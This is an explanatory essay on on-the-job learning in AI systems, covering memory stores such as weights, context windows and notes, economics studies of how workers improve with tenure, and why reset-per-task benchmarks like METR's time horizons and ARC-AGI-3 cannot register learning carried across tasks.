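# On-the-job learning in AI systems and why short-task tests miss it

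## What on-the-job learning is and where an AI system can store it

On-the-job learning is lasting improvement at a particular job that comes from doing it. A new hire at an accountancy firm arrives able to read a balance sheet. A year later she also knows which clients send their receipts late and what work her manager will send back, and she finishes a reconciliation in half the time. The term means the same kind of improvement in an AI system, wherever the system stores the experience it learned from. Researchers use a broader term, continual learning, for improving through a sequence of experiences while keeping what was useful before.

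### An ordinary deployment

Most AI assistants run on a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights by training the model on a very large body of text, adjusts them further, and releases the model. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. *Teaching AI to learn*, a piece of journalism published by Transformer in early 2026, points out that telling an assistant it did a good job doesn't change them.

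While it works, the model can take into account only the text in its context window: the instructions, the conversation so far, attached documents, and the results of any tools it has run. The window has limited space, so when a long piece of work fills it, older material has to be removed or summarized. A new session normally starts with an empty window.

The model is surrounded by ordinary software called the harness, or scaffold, which runs the tools, selects what goes into the context window and may save files between sessions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is a typical example. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, each session begins with a fresh context window, and knowledge carries over in two kinds of file, instructions that the user writes and notes that the model writes for itself from the user's corrections and preferences. The harness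 loads both at the start of the next session, but only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the model's notes. So when an assistant seems to remember someone, the harness has usually loaded a saved note into the context window without changing the model.

### The update rule

One line of notation covers all of this. It comes from the CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a set of simulated professional jobs on which the best system finished fewer than half of the assignments:

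(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

The letter n counts learning updates, and a single assignment can contain several. θ (theta) stands for the weights. s is the stored state, meaning everything the system retains outside its weights, both the text now in the context window and any saved notes or skills. e is the experience available to learn from, meaning what the system did, the results, and any feedback it received. U is the procedure that takes θ, s and e and produces new weights, a new stored state, or both. It might be a training run or just an instruction to the model to write down what it has learned.

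If the weights θ stay fixed, all the learning is in s. The CLE Team kept the weights fixed in every system it tested.

The rule is neutral about where learning should happen, which makes it a good starting point. But it also counts a harness saving a wrong note as an update. On-the-job learning requires the change to improve later work.

### One correction, three places to keep it

The stored state s includes both the context window and the files outside it. These behave differently, so it helps to count them as separate stores alongside the weights. Suppose an assistant drafts monthly reports for a client, and the client's editor sends the first one back with corrections to match the house style: "per cent" is two words, directors go by surname after the first mention, and the recommendation belongs at the top because the board rarely reads past page one.

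If the editor types this into the session, it sits in the context window and the model can follow it from the next paragraph on. This is in-context learning, in which the model does better because of material in the window, with no change to its weights. It is quick, and one correction can be enough. But the model loses the house style when the session closes. In a very long session it can lose part of it sooner, since a harness that shortens the history may keep the rule about "per cent" and drop the reason for putting the recommendation first.

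External memory preserves corrections after the session closes. The model or the user writes them to a file, and the harness loads that file into the new context window before next month's drafting starts. The house style can last for years this way, and a person can read, amend or delete it. The file affects a draft only if its text is in the window and the model applies it. Anthropic warns users that Claude treats these files as context, not as enforced settings, that it follows long files less reliably, and that it may choose arbitrarily between two conflicting rules. If a client changes their mind about "per cent", somebody needs to remove the old line, or the model may follow it instead of the new one.

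The last place to store the learning is the model's weights. Someone collects the drafts and the editor's corrected versions and trains the model on them until it writes in the house style without a saved file or a reminder in the context window. This takes far more work than saving a note, and the result is hard to inspect. One set of weights also normally serves every customer, and the next customer may want "%". Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a popular workaround. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so in principle each client could have its own set.

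Training on new material also risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when new training overwrites them. A network spreads what it knows over shared weights, so adjusting them to suit new material can damage what it learned before. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, taught a small model a thousand trivia facts in sequence. Its score on an older set of questions fell by 89 per cent when they trained all the weights, by 71 per cent with LoRA, and by only 11 per cent with their own method, which changes just the few memory slots most specific to each new fact. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, saw a similar trade-off on medical exam questions with an even smaller model. Large models may suffer less. According to the essay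 *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, size and broad initial training have already made forgetting much milder but have not eliminated it.

### Context, feedback and skill

"Experience" is a loose word for what builds up over a project, and it runs together at least three things.

Context means facts about the project, such as that the client's financial year starts in April, or that the sales figures come from a spreadsheet that somebody always corrects on the fifth of the month. Feedback is the record of what people accepted or rejected, and why. The reasons matter because they help an assistant apply the feedback to other work. An assistant that keeps only "move the recommendation up" will do so in reports, while one that also keeps the remark about the board can work out that the covering email should open with the recommendation too. Skill is doing a kind of work better.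 For instance, after twice having to rewrite a sentence about a total, an assistant might learn to check every total against its source before writing about it.

A rough way to tell them apart is to see what stays useful when the assistant moves to a new client. The facts about the old client become useless, and the old editor's preferences mostly do too, but the habit of checking totals still helps.

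The *Continual Learning Exam* divides knowledge more finely, into five kinds that later assignments draw from earlier ones. Earlier data and documents are context in the sense used here. User preferences come mostly from feedback, and tool procedures and working strategies are skill. The professional rules of a field could be either context or skill, depending on how general they are.

On-the-job learning is different from recalling a fact. An assistant can correctly answer a question about how the client writes "per cent" and then type "%" in the next report. Many memory tests check only the answer. The well-known LoCoMo test uses questions about long past conversations, and the CLE Team objects that such questions don't show whether the retained knowledge improves later work. Reusing saved files isn't improvement either. If last month's corrected report is in the shared folder, the assistant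 can copy its layout, but an assistant that had never met the client could do the same.

### Test batteries and generality

A test battery is a fixed set of tasks. People use the combined results to judge how capable or general a system is. The method comes from human intelligence testing. One task is not enough, because a system might be good at algebra but bad at planning, or might pass the task with a roundabout trick. So the tester samples many abilities and adds up the scores.

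*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that equals or beats a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its proficiency in each. Its test battery covers ten broad abilities, each worth a tenth of the total score. These come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 57 per cent overall and zero for long-term memory storage, which includes applying a user's corrections consistently over time without being reminded.

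That score is out of date, but the test's design is still instructive. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that a system with 90 per cent overall and zero on memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they advised people to report the whole profile as well as the total. Yet most of their storage items check whether a system can later recall something, such as a name, a grocery list or the ending of a draft novel. They do not track the quality of work over a project. Hendrycks and colleagues also deliberately left out specialised, economically valuable know-how because they wanted to measure general mental abilities. That is a reasonable choice, but much of what people learn on a job is this kind of know-how.

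Results like these are used in arguments about whether AGI has arrived. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the model with the tests and frameworks that researchers had proposed. One was ARC-AGI-3, which places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explained that the model was the same in both runs and that only what it could retain from one move to the next differed. This is memory within a task, not learning across a project, but the change in harness still raised the score by 37 percentage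 points. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists how to make memory and tool conditions comparable among the open questions for test batteries adapted from human tests.

### Where the argument started

The current argument gained attention in June 2025 with Dwarkesh Patel's *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*. Patel hosts a podcast on which he interviews AI researchers, and he estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools to help produce it. He tried to get the models to rewrite automatic transcripts for readability, pick out clips worth posting, and write essays with him passage by passage. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at these tasks, which are short, involve only text, and are about as well suited to language models as any work is.

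He complained less about the mark than about the models' failure to improve. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things over time. He wrote that people are useful mainly because they can "build up context, interrogate their own failures, and pick up small improvements", which is close to context, feedback and skill as described above.

He compared the situation to teaching the saxophone. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, hearing what comes out and adjusting. In his comparison, the teacher instead sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. Nobody learns to play this way, however much the teacher refines the notes.

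Patel did see learning within a session. When he rejected a bad paragraph and showed the model his own version, its suggestions for the next paragraph improved, but this improvement was lost when the session ended. Summaries did little to help. Claude Code would undo an optimisation that he and the model had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

This is one person's experience with the models of mid-2025, and his mark out of ten is an impression rather than a measurement. Parts of it are out of date. Patel wrote that there was no way to give a model high-level feedback, but by mid-2026 Claude Code was saving notes from corrections by default. Playing the saxophone is also close to the worst case for written instructions, whereas a house style is mostly written down already. Patel partly concedes this by making an exception for software engineering, where so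 much of the work is text. The stronger evidence seems to be that he kept hiring a human for transcripts that a model could technically rewrite, because the human would learn his preferences.

According to Transformer, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever later agreed with him about the bottleneck, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked. People now dispute whether long context windows and good notes can give an AI system this kind of improvement while its weights stay fixed. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* presents Patel's version of the case that they can, followed by his argument that the lessons have to change the weights. People also disagree about how much the answer matters. Some expect today's kind of model to transform the economy regardless, while Patel doubts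 that a system can ever hold a job it cannot learn.

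## How much human workers improve with time on a job

Patel's case depends on the claim that people build up most of their usefulness on a long project after they join it. Economists have measured how workers improve, mostly in jobs where output is easy to count, such as fitting car windows or answering customers' questions. These jobs aren't tests of general intelligence, but the studies provide numbers, and the argument about AI has had few.

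### Output by months on the job

Autoglass work is a good first case because people mostly do it alone, so it is clear who produced what. Shaw and Lazear (2008), in *Tenure and output*, used an autoglass company's records of each worker's output and pay. Output rose by 53 per cent with time on the job, most steeply in the first eight months.

This partly supports Patel's claim. A worker whose output rises 53 per cent started at about 65 per cent of the final level, so time on the job accounts for roughly a third of final output. That is a large share, but it would have to be more than half for Patel's claim to hold.

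The improvement can also stop early. Andrew Weiss found that newly hired production workers improved greatly in their first few months, but their gains then shrank rapidly, and they showed no noticeable improvement after six months.

Customer support is closer to the work that companies now give to AI systems. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a large business-software company. According to the paper's 2023 version, the agents answer technical questions from small American businesses by chat. A chat lasts 40 minutes on average, and agents spend much of that time working out what is wrong. The company gives each chat to whichever agent is free, so experienced agents don't get easier customers, which makes it fairer to compare them with new agents.

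The study mainly examines an AI assistant that the company introduced in stages, but it also provides evidence about the effect of experience, because some agents never had the assistant. *The Economics of Generative AI*, an article from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, plots their progress. Agents without the assistant improved unevenly, and after ten months they were resolving about 2.6 problems an hour. Those who got it in their fifth month were resolving about 3.2 by then. The assistant raised agents' output by an average of 15 per cent. It helped newer and weaker agents most, while the most experienced agents became slightly faster but did slightly lower-quality work.

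Agents with two months' experience who used the AI assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The developer had trained the assistant on the company's own chats, marking the ones by top performers, and it suggested replies and links to technical documents. So software could extract from other people's transcripts a good part of what agents learn in their first six months and give it to newcomers as text, which suggests that workers don't each have to learn a job from scratch. But people did the learning, and the developer then trained the results into the model, so this doesn't show an AI system learning on the job.

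Raw averages by tenure probably somewhat overstate how much workers improve with experience. Industry estimates quoted in *Generative AI at Work* put turnover in contact centres at 60 per cent a year, and if the weaker agents leave first, the average among those who remain rises even when nobody learns anything. The assistant was also not assigned at random after a small pilot, because managers chose who got it and when, mostly to avoid leaving customers waiting. The general pattern probably holds despite both problems, but the exact height of the curve might be wrong.

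### Whether the worker or the organisation keeps the learning

A factory's costs tend to fall as its total output grows. Weiss concluded that workers' learning by doing, the usual explanation, did not cause these gains, because the workers he studied had stopped improving within six months.

Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, studied how learning happened at a major car manufacturer's assembly plant, using detailed production data. Workers were an important channel for learning, but most of the knowledge did not stay with them. Levitt and colleagues note that this fits the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity.

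Suppose a worker notices that a door seal catches on one car in twenty. If she only learns to nudge it into place, the fix is lost when she leaves. If she reports it and an engineer alters the fixture, everyone who later works at that station benefits, even if they never hear of the problem. If most of a plant's improvements are of this second kind, a new shift should start close to the level the first shift has reached.

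In other jobs, the learning seems to stay with the worker, or at least to pass less easily to the next one. Caplin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *How Worker Productivity and Wages Grow with Tenure and Experience*, surveyed a representative sample of firms and found that earlier experience is a far from perfect substitute for time in the present job, though how well it substitutes varies a great deal between jobs. The firms' answers also implied that productivity grows faster than wages, so using pay to measure learning underestimates it. These findings rest on employers' judgements, and counts of output would be better evidence.

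If earlier experience only partly substitutes for experience in a new job, a worker who changes employer must lose some of the benefit of that experience. This loss is hard to measure because people are also older and more practised by the time they move. Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, got around this problem by studying heart surgeons in Pennsylvania, about 30 per cent of whom operated at two or more hospitals in an average quarter. The paper covers every coronary bypass operation in the state in 1994 and 1995, more than 38,000 in total, by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals.

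Leaving out the controls, their model of a patient's chance of dying in hospital is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bH + cO

Here p is the probability of death, H is the number of bypass operations the surgeon did at this hospital in the previous quarter, and O is the number the same surgeon did at other hospitals. The constants a, b and c come from fitting the model to the data. The controls cover how ill the patient was and, in most versions, the general record of the surgeon and the hospital. If the benefit of practice transfers fully between hospitals, b and c should be equal. If practice helps only at the hospital where it happens, b should be negative and c about zero.

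The benefit of practice was mostly confined to the hospital where the surgeon had practised. A surgeon with one standard deviation more operations at the same hospital had a death rate 0.34 percentage points lower there, against an average predicted risk of 1.8 per cent. For operations at other hospitals, the difference was 0.01 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. One surgeon, whom Huckman and Pisano picked because the contrast was so stark, lost 0.7 per cent of his patients at his main hospital and 6.8 per cent at another. After they adjusted for how ill the patients were, the second rate was still five times the first.

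The natural explanation is that surgeons get to know a particular team. Huckman and Pisano cite earlier research in which well-practised surgical teams operated with very little talking. Another possibility is that busy surgeons, who bring a hospital a lot of money, may get first pick of the nurses and anaesthetists. Huckman and Pisano used the surgeon's share of the hospital's bypasses as a rough measure of this influence. When they added it, the difference between b and c was no longer significant by the usual standards. Some surgeons and teams may also have suited each other from the first day, and the data can't separate that from improving together. And since H counts only the previous three months, the effect might come from keeping in practice with a team, and years of experience might add little.

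So this is good evidence that a surgeon's results depend on the hospital, but weaker evidence that learning there explains the difference. The statewide effect is also modest. Huckman and Pisano estimated that moving every such surgeon's patients to the surgeon's main hospital would prevent about 12 of 598 deaths a year.

Still, the surgeons' gains were harder to pass on than the car plant's. After Huckman and Pisano allowed for each hospital's general quality, the number of operations a surgeon had done there still mattered. That benefit seems to have been specific to the combination of surgeon and hospital, so a new surgeon could not simply inherit it from the hospital's procedures, and a surgeon who left could not take it to the next hospital. An assembly line consists of hundreds of repeated processes that the plant can measure and change one at a time. Knowing how a particular anaesthetist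 works is much harder to turn into a procedure. The car plant is the encouraging case for external memory in AI systems, because the organisation could keep a lesson after the person who learned it had left.

### METR's contractors and maintainers

In the journal version of the surgeon study, *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, Huckman and Pisano (2006) presented it as a study of freelancers, whose skills people often presume to be portable. A small software experiment also raises doubts about how portable skills are. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, hires skilled outside professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to measure how long its test tasks take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) also gave contractors some of METR's own work, from an internal code repository.

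They chose five issues, which are written requests to fix or change something in the code. One contained two separate jobs, so they split it, making six. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, the staff who look after the repository. That range comes from only four contractor timings:

| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
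| A charting step that crashed because a file path did not exist | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | 1 |
| A missing adjustment in a statistical routine | 20 min | 113 min | about 5.5 | 93 min | 0.25 |
| One half of the split issue | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | 1 |
| Short comments to add across ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 88 min | 0.75 |

Maintainers scored the work 1 if they could accept it as it stood, 0.75 if it had small blemishes, and 0.25 if it needed minor changes first. By that scale, the contractor on the statistical routine still hadn't quite finished after almost two hours. The contractor on the split issue worked on a slightly different version of it. The paper doesn't give the number of contractors, but there were at most four, since it has only four contractor timings. The other two jobs, one of which took a maintainer almost four hours, have no contractor timing.

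The gap is probably real, because the contractors took more than five times as long as the maintainer in all four timings. The size of the ratio is less certain. The contractors took 64 to 93 minutes longer on every job, whether the maintainer needed five minutes or twenty, which looks more like a fixed delay in getting started than a tenfold difference in speed. The same delay would add about a third to a job that takes a maintainer four hours. Some of the delay may also have causes other than missing context. When METR reviewed 50 recordings of people doing its ordinary tasks, it found that on the short ones they spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit.

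Another small check shows the same pattern. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors six fixes from SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real problems from open-source software. Annotators expected four of the fixes to take less than 15 minutes for an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code, but they took the contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The other two had estimates of one to four hours, and both took between two and three hours. The contractors were slower than expected on three of the four short fixes and about as fast as expected on the long ones, though the comparison relies on annotators' estimates and two long fixes are too few to generalize from.

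If most of the gap is time spent getting oriented, a contractor who stayed on would need less of that time on later tasks and might be close to a maintainer's speed within days. METR didn't keep any contractors on to test this, so its comparison gives some idea of how much knowing a project helps, but not of how long a newcomer takes to learn it. That learning time is what matters for Patel's claim about what people build up over a long project.

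The experiment is more informative about what the newcomers lacked. Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that is missing from the task description and unknown to most outside experts. For example, a maintainer can guess the cause of a bug from earlier bugs, knows where in the code to look, and knows whether the organisation wants a quick patch or a thorough repair. But the contractors also lacked some knowledge that they could have gained without ever seeing METR's code. They had to ask what DVC was (a tool for tracking versions of data) and remind themselves what bootstrapping was (a statistical method).

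Kwa and colleagues ran three AI models from 2024, GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the same issues. The models had the opposite trouble, in that they knew the tools and techniques but struggled with the wider codebase. In about 30 attempts, none of them fully completed the job of adding the comments across ten files, which was among the quickest for a maintainer. Their results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. Kwa and colleagues therefore suggest that the task lengths METR uses to rate models correspond better to the work of someone with little context. METR had designed its ordinary tasks to need little context.

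### Which kinds of improvement the studies found

At the car-glass company, the gain was probably mostly skill, since windscreens are much alike. METR's maintainers were ahead mainly because of context. The surgeons are harder to classify. Their technique presumably moved with them between hospitals, and what stayed behind looks like context in a broad sense, including the people, the equipment and the way a particular team works.

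Support agents gain all three at once. They gain context by learning the product. A manager gives each agent private feedback once a week, and might also explain a new software bug or a change in tax rules, or suggest how to deal with an angry customer. The agents also get better at diagnosis. According to *Generative AI at Work*, the best agents ask more questions before they settle on a cause, which takes longer at first but keeps them from solving the wrong problem.

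None of these studies isolates the effect of feedback. Every support agent had the weekly feedback session, so there is no group without it for comparison. This is unfortunate because Patel's complaint is largely about feedback.

Gains are large when a newcomer faces an unfamiliar codebase or product, or has a routine to master. METR measured by far the largest gain, but from by far the smallest sample. The best-measured large gain is in car glass work. Production workers improve a lot in their first few months but little after half a year, and surgeons gain little from extra practice at another hospital. Experienced support agents also got little from the assistant, perhaps because they already knew most of what it could suggest.

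Most of the improvement that these studies can date comes within the first months on the job. That may be partly because economists chose jobs whose output is easy to count, such as fitting windscreens. It is much harder to measure what an editor or an engineer adds in the third year of a project, for example by remembering why the team made a decision that turned out to be wrong. The studies don't cover that kind of work, so they neither confirm nor refute Patel's claim about it.

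### Whether something else limits AI systems

Even if people gain a lot from experience, an AI system may be failing for a different reason. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised this objection in a 2025 reply to Patel. He agreed that learning on the job is very useful, and he thought it plausible that the lack of it was the limiting factor in Patel's podcast work. But he thought something else was holding the models back on most useful tasks.

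His main example was software. Models at the time couldn't match a human engineer who had three hours, and he thought they usually failed because they were bad at long tasks or were confused. A better memory of last week's project would not have helped much. He guessed that companies weren't putting more effort into models that learn in use because they could improve their products more easily in other ways.

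The evidence from 2025 mostly supports Greenblatt's view. Kwa and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's o3 could complete about half of the tasks that take a person 110 minutes. They also read 32 failed attempts by the older o1 and found mostly general weaknesses. The model gave up too early in 16 of them, made an error of reasoning in 7, and planned badly or picked the wrong tool in 6. But tasks that need little context are unlikely to produce many failures from a lack of it, so this count was always going to favour Greenblatt. The internal repository is the better test because context did matter there, and the models had trouble with the wider codebase.

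Since then, models have become much better at long software tasks. By late 2026 they often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more. This partly vindicates Greenblatt, because developers achieved it while the weights still normally stayed fixed in use. So much progress would be surprising if the lack of on-the-job learning had been the main obstacle in software. But it also makes his objection a less useful guide to what comes next, because as the general weaknesses shrink, not knowing the project accounts for a larger share of the remaining failures.

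Very long tasks might blur the distinction between an experienced employee and a contractor. Kwa and colleagues chose one month of working time as a milestone partly because new employees begin to produce more value than they cost at about that point, although onboarding can take anywhere from a few weeks to more than a year. They suggest that a system able to do month-long tasks could acquire context as a new employee does. That seems plausible within a single task, but it leaves open whether the system would keep that context for the next task, as an experienced colleague would, or start without it, like a new contractor.

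## Why resetting after each task hides learning

Most tests of AI systems are episodic, meaning that the tester returns the system to the same starting state before each task. These tests therefore can't show whether the system would keep what it learned for the next task. Suppose an assistant doing a bookkeeping exercise works out that the sample company records refunds as negative sales. It starts the next exercise with an empty context window, an empty notes folder and the same weights as before. If the same company turns up again, the assistant has to work out again how it records refunds.

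### The argument from the starting state

In the CLE Team's notation, θ stands for the weights and s for everything the system stores outside them. Let the system start every task with the same θ₀ and s₀, and let f(x, θ₀, s₀) be its expected score on task x, meaning its average over many attempts. This average covers everything that happens during the task, including anything the system learns in the first hour and uses in the second. With N tasks, the expected score on the whole test is:

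[f(x₁, θ₀, s₀) + f(x₂, θ₀, s₀) + … + f(x_N, θ₀, s₀)] / N

On a real job, the second task would start from the weights and stored state left by the first. Here every term contains θ₀ and s₀, so nothing left over from one task can affect the score on another. Two systems that start alike and work alike within each task therefore get the same expected score, even if only one of them would have kept excellent notes for later tasks.

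If a system is reset after each task, the tester could shuffle the tasks, or run them all at once on separate copies of the system, without changing the expected score. The order of tasks does matter in an accountant's first year, because the accountant uses what they learned from earlier tasks to do later ones.

The argument holds only if the reset is complete and the two systems work the same way within a task. If the tester forgets to empty a shared folder, the second task no longer starts from s₀. The systems may also differ slightly within a task, because writing notes takes time. Under a tight time limit, the note-taker could score slightly lower, which would give a developer who tunes a product for episodic tests a small reason to switch the notes off.

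### Three invented systems

Some made-up numbers show how much this can matter. Three systems do a series of similar jobs for one client, and each job either succeeds or fails.

| System | Chance of success | Score on a reset test | Expected successes in 21 jobs | Expected successes in 40 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on every job | 60% | 12.6 | 24 |
| B | 60% on the first job, then one point more each time, up to 90% | 60% | 14.7 | 31.4 |
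| C | 70% on every job | 70% | 14.7 | 28 |

A and B get the same score on a reset test because B starts each task in the state it was in before its first job. Over 40 jobs for the client, however, B completes about seven more than A.

The reset test is more misleading when it compares B with C, because it ranks them in the wrong order for a long project. C scores ten points higher on the test, but B becomes as reliable as C by the eleventh job. By the twenty-first, B has completed as many jobs as C on average, and by the fortieth it has completed over three more. A client with only five jobs should still choose C, the system with the higher test score, because C would complete 3.5 of them on average and B 3.1.

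B's steady improvement is an optimistic assumption. Many human workers stop improving within months, and an AI system can get worse if it saves a wrong lesson. If B had stopped at 65 per cent, it would never have caught up with C. The example shows that nobody can tell from the reset scores alone whether a learner will win, not that it usually will.

### Why METR makes its tasks independent

Testers have good reasons for resetting systems after each task, and METR, the non-profit whose contractors took so much longer than its maintainers, is fairly open about its own. METR is known for measuring AI systems' time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it is predicted to complete with a 50% success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning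 and cybersecurity, and METR designs them to be self-contained and well specified.

One reason for resetting is fairness. The people whom METR times generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI system, and neither would have a fair chance at a task that depended on a conversation from months earlier. METR can't reset people's memories, so it gets a similar effect by choosing tasks that need no earlier knowledge of the project. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelance contractor.

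Independence also makes the statistics much simpler. Kwa and colleagues estimate the time horizon by fitting this curve to a system's successes and failures:

p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time that successful people typically took, and h is the system's time horizon. The number β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half. When t equals h, p is 50 per cent. The formula uses the same h for a system's first task and its hundredth. For a system that learned on the job, h would have to depend on how much related work it had already done, and METR could no longer plot the system as a single point.

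METR launches six independent runs of each task, about a thousand in all, and in theory can finish them in about a day. If memory carried over between runs, the second run of a task might reuse the answer from the first. The results in a sequence of forty tasks would also no longer be independent, because a bad lesson from the third task could spoil the remaining thirty-seven. To get six independent measurements, METR would have to run the whole sequence six times, with the tasks in each sequence run one after another.

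Resetting after each task also makes automatic grading easier. A program can check whether a self-contained piece of code runs faster than before. If the right answer depends on what the client said five tasks ago, the program also needs that history, and somebody has to decide what counts as correct when the system has already made a mistake in an earlier task.

This convenience has drawbacks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's admission that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgements. None of the original tasks involved dealing with other agents, and very few penalized mistakes. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, because how well a system works on its first day is worth knowing, and the time horizon is a reasonable attempt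 to measure it. But the criticism does apply to people who use the time horizon to predict how the system would do in its second month.

METR's definition of a task also leaves out what workers learn through repetition. It doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could solve one each. This seems right for measuring how hard a problem is. But many jobs consist largely of short, similar pieces of work, and a thousand accountants doing one reconciliation each would never reach the speed of one accountant who had done several hundred.

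### METR's more recent limits

Nine months after the time-horizon paper, one of its main authors published a list of limitations through METR. All the tasks were self-contained and none involved a back-and-forth with a person, while most months-long human projects require collaboration. The note therefore leaves open whether a three-year time horizon would mean that a system can replace an employee who gets ordinary feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. METR had no tasks that could distinguish the two. Feedback is one of the main things people learn from on a job, so this is a large omission for studying on-the-job learning, though METR never set out to measure that.

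Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, similarly criticizes most AI tests for leaving out how workplace tasks connect to other tasks and how their goals can change as people work on them.

In November 2026 METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended. In one of them, models designed new AI tests, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. These additions address the complaint that the tasks were too short and too tidy, but longer or messier tasks do not by themselves let a system carry anything from one task to the next.

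### Learning inside a long task

A serious objection to the whole argument is that a system can't finish a long enough task without learning as it goes. METR describes a typical multi-hour task as debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. A system that forgot those attempts would keep repeating them and fail. A task that takes a month or a year starts to look like a job, so a high enough time horizon might be evidence of on-the-job learning.

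The objection is right about learning within a task. The function f includes such learning, and a system that learns quickly during a long task should score better than one that doesn't. ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games on which GPT-6 Astra did much better when it could keep its reasoning, is a good example because its designers built it around this kind of learning.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine ideas from earlier ones. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the system needed and squares the result, with a cap on the extra credit for beating the human. A system that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1 per cent. In a five-level game, the last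 level counts five times as much as the first, so most of the credit comes from levels where earlier discoveries are useful.

When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models it listed scored 0.5 per cent. Scores have risen very quickly since, and they depend heavily on how much the harness lets the model keep between moves:

| Model and date of report | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
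|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, September 2026 | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The GPT-5.6 Sol figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and OpenAI produced the higher one itself. OpenAI's harness kept the model's reasoning from move to move and summarized old material instead of cutting it off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they are general-purpose and available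 to every customer. The December figures are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort. With the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, Astra's score rose from 38.6 per cent at medium effort to 62.7 per cent at maximum. When the harness kept Astra's reasoning, every setting in that range scored above 98 per cent. Perhaps a model that has only its notes must work out much of the game again at each move, and extra effort partly makes up for that.

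So a test can reward learning within a task, and today's best systems are very good at it when the tasks are this short. The designers aimed for games a person can finish within about 20 minutes, and most take only a few minutes.

The designers also made sure that playing one game would help little with the next. The foundation checked whether a single program could solve two games and be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too alike. This is sensible for a test of how people and machines handle something new, but it removes the overlap between tasks that a worker on a long project learns from. A player might still develop a general skill at such games, but the official leaderboard tries to discount even that when a system has acquired it through special preparation. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score is strong evidence that it can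 learn a small, strange game efficiently, but the test doesn't measure whether its fortieth week with the same client would go better than its first.

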